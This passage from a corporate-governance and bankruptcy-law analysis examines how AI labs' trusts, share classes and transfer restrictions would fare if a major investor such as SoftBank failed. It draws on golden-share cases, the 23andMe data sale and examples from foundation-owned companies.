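| *Intervention Energy* (2016) | The main lender | One unit of ownership | About $140 million | No |
| *Franchise Services of North America* (2018) | A subsidiary of an investment bank | $15 million of preferred stock | $3 million, owed to its parent | Yes |
| *Pace Industries* (2020) | Preferred shareholders | A majority of the preferred stock | None | No |

Intervention Energy was an oil and gas company that had broken the terms of its loan from EIG, an energy investor. EIG agreed to be lenient in return for one unit of ownership and a rule that the company needed every owner's approval to file for bankruptcy. The company later filed without EIG's approval.

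EIG asked the Delaware bankruptcy court to dismiss the case. Intervention Energy replied that EIG had no duty to act in the company's interests, relying on *Lake Michigan Beach*, in which an Illinois judge had refused to enforce a similar veto (Mondaq, *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Invalidates on Public Policy Grounds a Golden Share Provision*). Skadden (2017) notes that Judge Kevin Carey declined to decide whether state law allowed the veto and relied on federal public policy instead. He held that EIG was mainly a creditor and owed "no duty to anyone but itself" (quoted in JD Supra), so the veto amounted to a waiver of the company's right to seek bankruptcy protection. Courts had upheld vetoes in two earlier cases. Gibson Dunn reports that Carey declined to follow one and distinguished the other because nobody in it had questioned how the creditor got its shares.

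Franchise Services, a car rental company, had raised $15 million by selling preferred stock to a subsidiary of the bank Macquarie. The company's charter required the preferred shareholder's consent to a bankruptcy. The company filed without that consent, and the bankruptcy court dismissed the case. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Shareholder Veto of Chapter 11 Petition* (2018) reports that the Fifth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in 2018, holding that federal law doesn't stop a "bona fide shareholder" from voting against a petition just because it is also an unsecured creditor. The investor had put in five times as much as its parent was owed, so the court could believe that it had bought the stock as an investment. Mondaq's *In re Franchise Services of North America, Inc* stresses that the court limited its ruling to those facts and did not think the case involved a golden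 share.

A mission trust fits neither case well. It isn't a lender protecting a loan, and it may have held its share for years before the lab got into trouble. But it has put no money into the lab, and its trustees serve a public purpose, not the lab's creditors. *Pace Industries* is the more worrying precedent for a lab that files in Delaware. Judge Mary Walrath refused to let shareholders block the filing, even though they weren't creditors, because the company needed bankruptcy protection and its other owners and creditors would have suffered without it.

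A supplier with a veto would be even harder to classify. If Google got a veto in return for excusing a missed payment by Anthropic, the deal would look like EIG's, but Google could argue that its large stake made it a genuine shareholder.

Anthropic's trust doesn't need a veto over a voluntary bankruptcy filing, because the board has to authorise the filing and the trust elects most of the board. A court is much more likely to respect a refusal by directors, who owe duties to the company, than a veto by an outsider. The OpenAI Foundation has even more influence over a filing because it can replace directors at any time.

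Even a valid veto would only delay a bankruptcy. Both labs are businesses, so section 303(a) doesn't protect them from an involuntary petition. Three creditors with undisputed unsecured claims totalling a little over $20,000 can usually file one if the lab isn't paying its debts. A veto could also harm the lab, because until someone files, there is no automatic stay to stop a lender with a claim on its chips or models from seizing them.

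### Can purpose count in a sale?

United Healthcare System, which ran a nonprofit hospital in Newark, New Jersey, filed for bankruptcy in 1997. Its board chose to sell to Saint Barnabas, a nonprofit health system, but the bankruptcy judge thought a rival offer was better financially and refused to approve the deal. A federal district court reversed him, and Saint Barnabas got the hospital's assets. The court held that he should not have treated the sale as a simple auction, because a charity's directors have a duty to its mission as well as to its creditors.

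That decision is the best authority for accepting less money to protect a mission, but the seller was a charity. Congress strengthened charities' position in 2005 by adding section 541(f) and the charity rule in section 363(d). Neither provision covers a public benefit corporation that sells shares to investors. A lab with that structure would have to argue by analogy that its directors also have a legal duty to a public purpose, and that the court should respect their judgment when two bids are close.

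The genetic testing company 23andMe was an ordinary business, but it held unusually sensitive genetic data on about 15 million customers. It filed for chapter 11 in Missouri in March 2025. Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction in May with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million. The court allowed a final round of bidding, and TTAM won.

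More than two dozen states sued in June, arguing that 23andMe couldn't sell genetic data without each customer's express consent. The court had appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on a sale of personal data. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policies, set up a privacy advisory board and let customers delete their data. It also agreed to limits on any later sale of the data. Most of the states dropped their objections, but a few, including California, did not.

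Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on June 27, and it closed in July. Under the deal, 23andMe would move its data into a new subsidiary and sell that subsidiary to TTAM. This helped the estate argue that it wasn't handing the data to an outsider, even though control of the data would change. Indirect transfers can evidently defeat privacy rules as well as a lab's share restrictions.

TTAM's bid was $49 million, or 19%, higher than Regeneron's, so the judge never had to decide whether creditors should accept less for the sake of privacy. The case does show that objections can change a sale's terms. TTAM had good reason to offer concessions because each one reduced the risk of an appeal or a long delay.

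A lab's public purpose is most likely to affect its sale when the lab has run out of cash but is still worth more than it owes. Suppose an insolvent lab gets two bids to buy the whole business, one for $30 billion from a company that would close the safety team and the other for $28 billion from a company that would keep it. If the lab owes $40 billion, the lower bid costs creditors $2 billion, and the court would probably reject it unless the creditors agreed. If the lab owes only $25 billion, either bid pays creditors in full, and shareholders bear the $2 billion difference. The board could then justify the lower bid by its duty to balance profit and purpose, which those shareholders accepted when they invested.

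### Selling model weights and user data

A lab's most valuable asset in a liquidation might be its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has the weights and enough chips can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. Buyers would also be interested in the lab's conversations with users, which contain business secrets, medical questions and examples that could help train other models.

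The Code has a procedure for selling the conversations but not the weights. If a company's privacy policy says it won't transfer personal information to outsiders, its estate can sell that information only in line with the policy, or after an ombudsman has had a chance to advise and the court finds that the sale wouldn't violate other law. Weights aren't personal information in the ordinary sense, though a model may have memorised some.

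| Protection in the 23andMe sale | Equivalent for user conversations | Equivalent for model weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy ombudsman | The same, if the privacy policy restricts transfers | No automatic right, but the lab could ask the court to hear from a technical expert |
| Customers could delete their data | Users could delete their conversations | No reliable way to remove one person's data from a trained model |
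| The buyer kept the old privacy policy | The buyer could do the same | The buyer could keep the lab's security and safety rules |
| Limits on a later sale | The same | A ban on reselling or publishing the weights |
| State laws on genetic data | General privacy laws | Export controls, and national-security review of some foreign buyers |

By June 2025 about 1.9 million 23andMe customers had asked the company to delete their data. Those requests put pressure on every bidder, because the data for sale shrank as customers lost trust. Users of a failed AI lab would have no similar power over its model weights.

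Weights are also easy to copy, so an estate could sell copies to several buyers. If one buyer would pay $12 billion for sole ownership but four would each pay $5 billion for a copy, selling four copies would raise $8 billion more for creditors. Each copy would increase the risk of theft or misuse, but a court that considered only the price would have little reason to refuse the sales.

The controlling body can object before the sale goes that far. According to loops, Anthropic's September charter required the company to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. While Anthropic's board ran the bankruptcy, the trust's directors could vote against a sale to a careless buyer or propose security conditions. If the judge appointed a trustee to replace management, the directors would lose those powers. The trust could still ask the judge to make the buyer accept the conditions,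 but it would need to show creditors that safer terms would not cost them much.

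## Choosing protections and testing them

A lab can protect its mission by controlling who has votes or who owns its shares. Controlling votes makes a shareholder's collapse less dangerous no matter who buys the stake, while controlling ownership helps keep out buyers who could pressure the lab even without votes. Both usually make the shares less attractive to investors, so a lab has to weigh protection against its ability to raise money.

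### Investor stock without votes

Permanently non-voting stock is the simplest design. Whoever buys it from a failed investor gets a claim on profits and a narrow veto over charter changes that harm the class. Snap sold only non-voting stock to the public in 2017 and still raised $3.4 billion. But investors generally pay less for such stock. Studies of US companies with two listed classes of stock have often put the value of a vote at 5% to 10% of the share price. At 5%, a lab raising $30 billion would have to issue about 5% more shares. The protection is most likely to fail when a lab needs money and gives investors votes to get it.

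Anthropic's Class N stock avoids some of that cost because it generally gains votes when an outsider buys it, but a forced sale can give one buyer a large block of new votes. US bank regulators have addressed this problem. An investor that holds non-voting bank shares to stay below the Federal Reserve's control limits can generally transfer them with votes only in a widespread public sale, in sales where no buyer gets 2% or more of a voting class, or to someone who would control the bank without them.

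A lab could copy the 2% limit. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would make up about 20% of the voting class after a sale, so Amazon would need at least 11 separate buyers, or a public offering, to pass on all the votes. It would probably get a lower price than one determined buyer would pay for the whole block.

### Control that investors never own

A control share held by a trust keeps the power to choose directors out of every investor's estate. This arrangement costs the lab money only if investors dislike it. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic's duty to balance profit and purpose could lead some investors to discount the stock, and a trust that enforces the duty might add to that discount.

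The trust may also take years to gain its full power. When Anthropic set up its trust, the trustees could choose only one of five directors, as Morley and colleagues explain. They would get a second and then a third as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets. If a large investor had failed before the third appointment, the trust would not yet have had a board majority. A lab that phases in a trust should therefore avoid relying on one fragile investor during the phase-in.

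A nonprofit's right to appoint directors works in much the same way, but an assessor must also look for a separate right to remove them. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe such a right in OpenAI's charter. Holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months. If the Foundation still owned 26% of OpenAI and each share had one vote, a buyer of SoftBank's 13% would have 17.6% of the other votes (13 ÷ 74). That is about a quarter of the votes needed to remove directors and just over half of those needed to block a removal.

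Fried and Reiter think this power has little effect because the Foundation can replace a removed director immediately. The Foundation's majority in director elections depends on it keeping one share of a special class, so a reviewer should check that it cannot pledge or sell that share.

A founders' control share costs little to set up and lets founders sell or give away ordinary stock without losing control. Anthropic's seven founders owned only 12.6% of the equity at its listing, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The design's strength depends on the founders' finances and their ability to agree. It is much safer if several people share control and none of them can pledge their part.

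In a steward-owned company, people committed to its purpose hold the votes and cannot sell control for personal profit. An outside foundation often holds a veto share, typically with about 1% of the votes and no claim on profits, which lets it block a sale of the company or a change to these rules. Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave such a veto to the Purpose Foundation in 2018.

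A veto share alone would not protect a lab whose investors elect the board. The buyer of a failed investor's shares could help replace the directors and cut safety spending without selling the company or changing its charter. Ecosia doesn't have this problem because its stewards hold the other votes. Raising money is also harder, because investors in a company that nobody can sell usually expect dividends or repayment of their shares. An AI lab that spends more than it earns cannot easily offer either.

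### Limits on who may own the shares

A rule that requires the board's consent to every transfer works best if the lab puts it in the bylaws before issuing the shares. The rule makes the shares harder to sell and therefore to borrow against. The Next Web compared SoftBank's 2018 loan against listed Alibaba shares, priced at 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate, with its proposed OpenAI loan, priced at 4.25 points above one. On $10 billion, the difference is $275 million a year. Transfer restrictions explain only part of that difference, since SoftBank's other debts and doubts about OpenAI's value must also have worried lenders.

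Limits on pledges reduce the chance that a lender ends up with the shares. But they can exclude investors who need to borrow, and a carefully drafted loan can avoid them. A limit that covers only pledges would miss SoftBank's $10 billion loan, which, according to Singh, depends on the value of its OpenAI shares but does not formally pledge them. A better limit would cover any debt whose terms depend on the value of the lab's shares, including debts of the holder's parent companies. The lab could then allow small loans and require its consent for larger ones.

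A cap on any one holding keeps one shareholder's failure from putting too many shares on the market, but it also limits how much the largest investors can contribute. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI bought about 5.9% of the company at the $852 billion valuation, so a 5% cap would have excluded more than $7 billion of it. The cap should be in the charter, because a contract like the one that limited Amazon to 12% of Anthropic may not bind the next owner of the shares. It should also treat companies under common control, and investors who act as a group, as one holder.

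A right of first refusal costs little until a sale, when it may put off other bidders and lower the price.

### How the designs compare

In the table, "holds" means the protection still works after the event, and "holds if" gives the condition it depends on. "Fails" means the measure gives the lab no useful protection.

| Design | Bankruptcy sale | Lender takes the shares | Government or court order | Clawback | Lab's own insolvency |
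| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanently non-voting stock | Holds: the buyer gets no general vote | Holds: the lender gets no general vote either | Holds: a forced sale creates no votes | Holds if the lab can repay without selling votes | Fails: creditors can cancel the stock, and the new charter must ban non-voting shares |
| Non-voting stock that gains votes on sale | Holds if other voters outweigh the buyer | Holds if they also outweigh the lender or its buyer | Holds if the deadline allows sales to many buyers | Holds if the lab can repay without selling votes | Fails: creditors can cancel the stock |
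| Control share held by a trust | Holds: the investor never owned it | Holds: the investor could not pledge it | Holds: an order against the investor doesn't reach it | Holds if the lab doesn't weaken the trust to raise cash | Fails: a plan can cancel the share |
| Appointment rights held by a nonprofit | Holds if buyers can't remove directors repeatedly | Holds if lenders can't either | Holds if the sale doesn't unite the votes needed for removal | Holds if the nonprofit can repay any gifts from the investor | Fails: a plan can end the rights |
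| Founders' control share | Holds if no single founder's bankruptcy decides the vote | Holds if founders can't pledge their part | Holds if the order doesn't target the founders | Holds if the founders don't give up votes for new money | Fails: a plan can cancel the share |
| Board consent to transfers | Holds if the bylaw came before the shares | Holds if it covers pledges and lenders' sales | Holds if the authority respects the board's choice | Fails: the estate wants cash, not a transfer | Fails: new owners can write new bylaws |
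| Right of first refusal | Holds if the court enforces it and buyers have cash | Holds if it covers lenders' sales and buyers act in time | Holds if the authority accepts the chosen buyers | Fails: it doesn't stop a claim for cash | Fails: the lab can't pay, and creditors can cancel the shares |
| Limits on pledges | Fails: an estate can sell unpledged shares | Holds if they cover indirect loans and parent companies | Fails: no loan is involved | Fails: no loan is involved | Fails: the lab's creditors don't need a pledge |
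| Cap on any one holding | Holds if it binds the buyer | Holds if it counts shares that lenders hold | Holds if there are enough separate buyers | Holds if it kept the investor's payments small enough to repay | Fails: a new charter can drop it |
| Veto share | Holds if investors can't elect the board | Holds if the lender can't elect it either | Holds if the buyers can't elect it | Holds if the veto holder refuses to trade the veto for cash | Fails: a plan can cancel it |

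The results in the clawback column depend mostly on money. An estate that demands cash gets no votes, but the lab may have to offer votes to whoever replaces that cash. In the last column, which covers the lab's own insolvency, every design fails unless creditors agree to keep it, so the lab's best defence is to hold enough cash and start negotiating early.

Companies without outside investors avoid most of these risks. At Bosch, the German engineering group, an industrial trust holds 93% of the votes and a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the equity, as Fried and Reiter describe. The founder's descendants hold the other votes. No investment fund's bankruptcy could put control of Bosch up for sale, but Bosch can't raise money the way OpenAI and Anthropic have without changing that structure.

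### Could a lab afford to buy out SoftBank?

Suppose SoftBank had to sell its 13% of OpenAI, and OpenAI had a right to match the winning bid.

| OpenAI's valuation | 13% at full value | 13% at a 30% discount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $300 billion (a critic's estimate) | $39 billion | $27 billion |
| $852 billion (March 2026) | $111 billion | $78 billion |
| $1.25 trillion (autumn 2026) | $163 billion | $114 billion |

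The 30% discount is an assumption, but a large discount is plausible. The Next Web wrote in May that lenders seemed to be assuming a bigger discount on OpenAI shares than a few months earlier.

Even $78 billion would be very hard to raise. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and the accompanying private sale, according to Zinner, so OpenAI would need two-thirds of that to replace one shareholder. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the latest fundraising in early November. By December 1, OpenAI had cut its planned raise from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it expected, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

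The table's first row is cheaper, but it describes a market in which OpenAI's value has collapsed and few investors want to buy. The lab would also need the money for computing and salaries. Delaware law forbids a company to buy back shares if that would impair its capital, which broadly means leaving it with debts greater than its assets. And buying from a struggling investor at too low a price could lead to a clawback.

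OpenAI would therefore need to be able to assign the right to buyers it had already approved. If OpenAI paid $3 billion and 15 pension funds or other investors paid $5 billion each, they would raise the $78 billion. Each investor would get about 0.8% of OpenAI, and none would have SoftBank's influence.

The right should also allow a partial purchase. If the approved buyers could raise only $60 billion, they could buy about 10% of OpenAI and leave 3% for the outside bidder. The seller may resist this, since a bidder who wants a large block might withdraw if offered a small one. A lab should negotiate this term before the investor pays for its shares, when the investor has the most reason to agree.

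A short deadline makes a matching right easier for a court and creditors to accept. If creditors could earn 5% a year on $78 billion, a 30-day wait would cost them about $320 million and a 90-day wait about $960 million. They would also risk the price falling or the outside bidder leaving. Bidders dislike matching rights even with a short deadline, because they will win only if the lab and its allies, who understand the business better, think the price is too high.

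Thirty days is probably too short to find 15 buyers, so the lab needs to arrange them in advance. Buyers would charge a fee for a binding promise to provide the money. At 0.5% a year, $75 billion of promises would cost $375 million a year, so a lab might sensibly pay for promises covering only part of the stake. A non-binding list of approved buyers is much cheaper, but some of them may lose interest in the same slump that brings down the shareholder.

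A lender's sale could happen even faster, since ten days' notice is usually enough. Before agreeing to the pledge, the lab should ask the lender to accept a longer notice period.

### Before the investor pays

The lab's lawyers should do most of the work before the investor pays, because a later restriction may not bind existing shares.

1. Choose the class of stock and work out how many votes each possible buyer would get.
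2. Put transfer restrictions in the charter or bylaws, and note them on the share certificate or in the notice to the holder.
3. Define transfers to include pledges, options and changes of control over the holder.
4. Agree on a right of first refusal that the lab can assign, with a fixed deadline and a method for pricing the shares if the seller bundles them with other assets.
5. Ask for security for any later instalment, such as a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the investor doesn't.
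6. Keep evidence of the price and the source of the money.

An outside reviewer should ask for the same documents. If a lab won't show a contract, the reviewer should assume that the protection in it fails. That may be unfair to the lab, but the reviewer has no reason to rely on terms that no outsider can read.

### While the shareholder is healthy

The lab should repeat the vote count at least once a year, and again before a funding round or listing. According to SoftBank Group, SoftBank's OpenAI preferred shares will automatically convert to common shares if OpenAI lists. Any restriction or special right that applies only to preferred stock could end then.

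The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis has pointed out that nobody has stress-tested Anthropic's trust. Gadinis (2026) also notes that a company's legal form allocates authority over safety but doesn't direct how people use that authority. A useful test therefore has to cover the decisions people make as well as the legal documents.

A lab could run such a test in a day. It would pick its most fragile large holder and assume that the holder files for bankruptcy, then repeat the test with a lender selling the shares in ten days. The general counsel would have to find the restrictions and show that they bind the shares. The finance chief would work out how long the lab's cash would last without the holder's next payment. Directors and trustees would then receive two bids, a high one from an investor hostile to the mission and a lower one from an approved group, and decide what they could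 lawfully do.

The lab should record a failure whenever someone has to rely on a document they can't find, a vote they haven't counted or money that nobody has promised. It should also repeat the exercise with one of the controlling body's board seats empty.

### At the first signs of distress

| Warning sign | What it may mean | What the lab should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance against the holder's default gets more expensive | Lenders think a default is more likely | Check when the holder's debts fall due |
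| The holder's debt gets close to its own limit | It may soon have to sell something | Ask which assets it would sell first |
| Banks shrink a planned loan or demand a guarantee | They doubt what the shares are worth | Ask for the loan's price triggers |
| The holder asks the lab to waive a restriction | It wants to raise cash from the shares | Attach conditions to any consent |
| Private trades fall well below the last valuation | A margin call may be close | Recalculate the holder's loan-to-value ratio |
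| An instalment arrives late | The holder is short of cash | Find replacement funding |
| The holder hires restructuring advisers | A bankruptcy filing may be weeks away | Hire a bankruptcy lawyer and call approved buyers |

Several of these signs appeared at SoftBank. In February, IFR reported that SoftBank's debt ratio had almost tripled in 18 months to 20.6%, against a normal limit of 25%. *SoftBank seeks USD 10 billion loan backed by OpenAI shares*, published by The Paypers, reported that the annual cost of insuring SoftBank's debt against default rose to about 3.6% of the amount insured, close to a one-year high, when it sought the loan. If creditors would recover 40% after a default, that price implies roughly a 6% chance of default each year (3.6 ÷ 0.6). The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk.

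SoftBank's share price had meanwhile risen 31.5% since the start of the year. Shareholders gain if a risky investment pays off, while lenders get back only what they are owed, so a lab that watched only the share price would have missed the lenders' concern.

But no default followed, and SoftBank's debt ratio had fallen by June. A lab should therefore treat a warning as a reason to prepare. Publicly casting doubt on a healthy investor could frighten the investor's lenders and help cause the sale the lab wanted to avoid.

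If a shareholder's financial trouble looks serious, a voluntary sale to approved buyers is usually the best outcome, because the shareholder's managers can still negotiate and don't have to sell on a court's timetable. The lab should offer to review buyers quickly, and the shareholder should keep evidence that the price is fair.

### After a filing

On the first day, the lab should stop any automatic step to cancel the bankrupt investor's shares or votes, and its lawyers should send the estate the restrictions and the names of approved buyers. Within the first two weeks, the finance chief should plan for the loss of any unpaid instalment and gather records of what the investor paid.

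Before the court approves bidding procedures, the lab should ask for a timetable that its approved buyers can meet. Once the sale closes, the lab should count the votes again and check who owns each buyer. If a lender or a government controls the sale, the work is similar but the timetable may be much shorter or longer.

### The case against strong insulation

Measures that protect a company's insiders from a failed shareholder's creditors also protect them from every other shareholder. Insiders who can't lose their jobs may serve themselves or make bad decisions for years. Anthropic's founders own 12.6% of the company, so a decision that cost it $100 million would cost them $12.6 million. Once they have given away 80% of their shares, the same decision would cost them only about $2.5 million, yet they would still control 50.1% of the general vote. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic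 more or less indefinitely.

A trust or nonprofit has no such personal stake, but it may answer to nobody. Fried and Reiter call its members "agents without principals" because they have power over a company and no one else can replace them. Critics usually say they will be too weak. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted from its original commitments, because Microsoft and the staff got Sam Altman reinstated. Fried and Reiter argue that such people can also harm both investors and the mission by doing too much.

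Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

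Fried and Reiter's other example is Altman's brief removal from OpenAI. They recount that the directors reinstated him after 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. Some of the researchers most concerned about safety later left to start competitors, and Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors may have made OpenAI less safe.

Two cases can't show how often this happens. The Ben & Jerry's board worked tolerably for about 20 years before the dispute, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. But the paper shows that legal control is worth little if staff, customers or partners can leave. Similarly, if a shareholder's collapse forced a share sale, a trust could keep every vote and still lose its influence if the lab's researchers sided with the new investor.

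Supporters of insulation often point to companies owned by foundations. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, has outside shareholders, but a foundation appoints a majority of its directors. Earlier research found that Danish foundation-owned companies were on average about as profitable as others. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that these companies tended to do better when the foundation kept more distance from their managers. The OpenAI Foundation has little such distance, because all but one of its directors also sit on the board of the business.

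Fried and Reiter reply that these companies are poor guides to AI labs. Novo Nordisk's foundation needs profits to pay for medical research, and the trust that controls Hershey needs them to run a school, but an AI lab's controlling body may have to give up profits to prevent harm. This difference is a good reason to doubt that AI labs will perform as well. It matters less to whether control survives, because the foundation would keep its votes if a Novo Nordisk investor went bankrupt, whatever the foundation's purpose.

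Hershey also shows that insulation can cost investors money. In 2002 its trust planned to sell the company, and the shares jumped by about a quarter. Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed the sale, and the trust dropped it. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. Their estimate doesn't measure any benefit to the local community, which the attorney general was trying to protect.

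The evidence on the cost of capital is mixed. According to Jay Ritter's data in Lichtenberg, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes probably didn't cause the higher returns, because founders of the most promising companies can demand terms that other founders can't. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a once-brilliant founder stays too long. Anthropic raised a record sum with five classes of stock, so investors accept strong insulation when they want the shares badly enough, though they may be less willing after a slump.

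Fried and Reiter prefer to let a large majority of investors dismiss the controlling body, as Anthropic's original trust agreement did. A holding period, like the one the agreement set for lawsuits, could stop outsiders who buy a failed investor's shares from using that power immediately.

Suppose holders of 75% of a lab's voting shares can dismiss its trustees, and a hostile buyer acquires 13% from a bankrupt investor. If the buyer can vote at once, it needs another 62%, or 71% of the remaining shares. If the lab bars the buyer's shares from voting for dismissal for two years but still counts them in the total, the other shareholders must supply the full 75%, or 86% of the remaining shares. Long-standing investors could still remove trustees they had lost confidence in. In *Williams v. Geier* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a charter that gave longer-held shares more votes. A waiting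 period that applied to every buyer would also not depend on the seller's bankruptcy.
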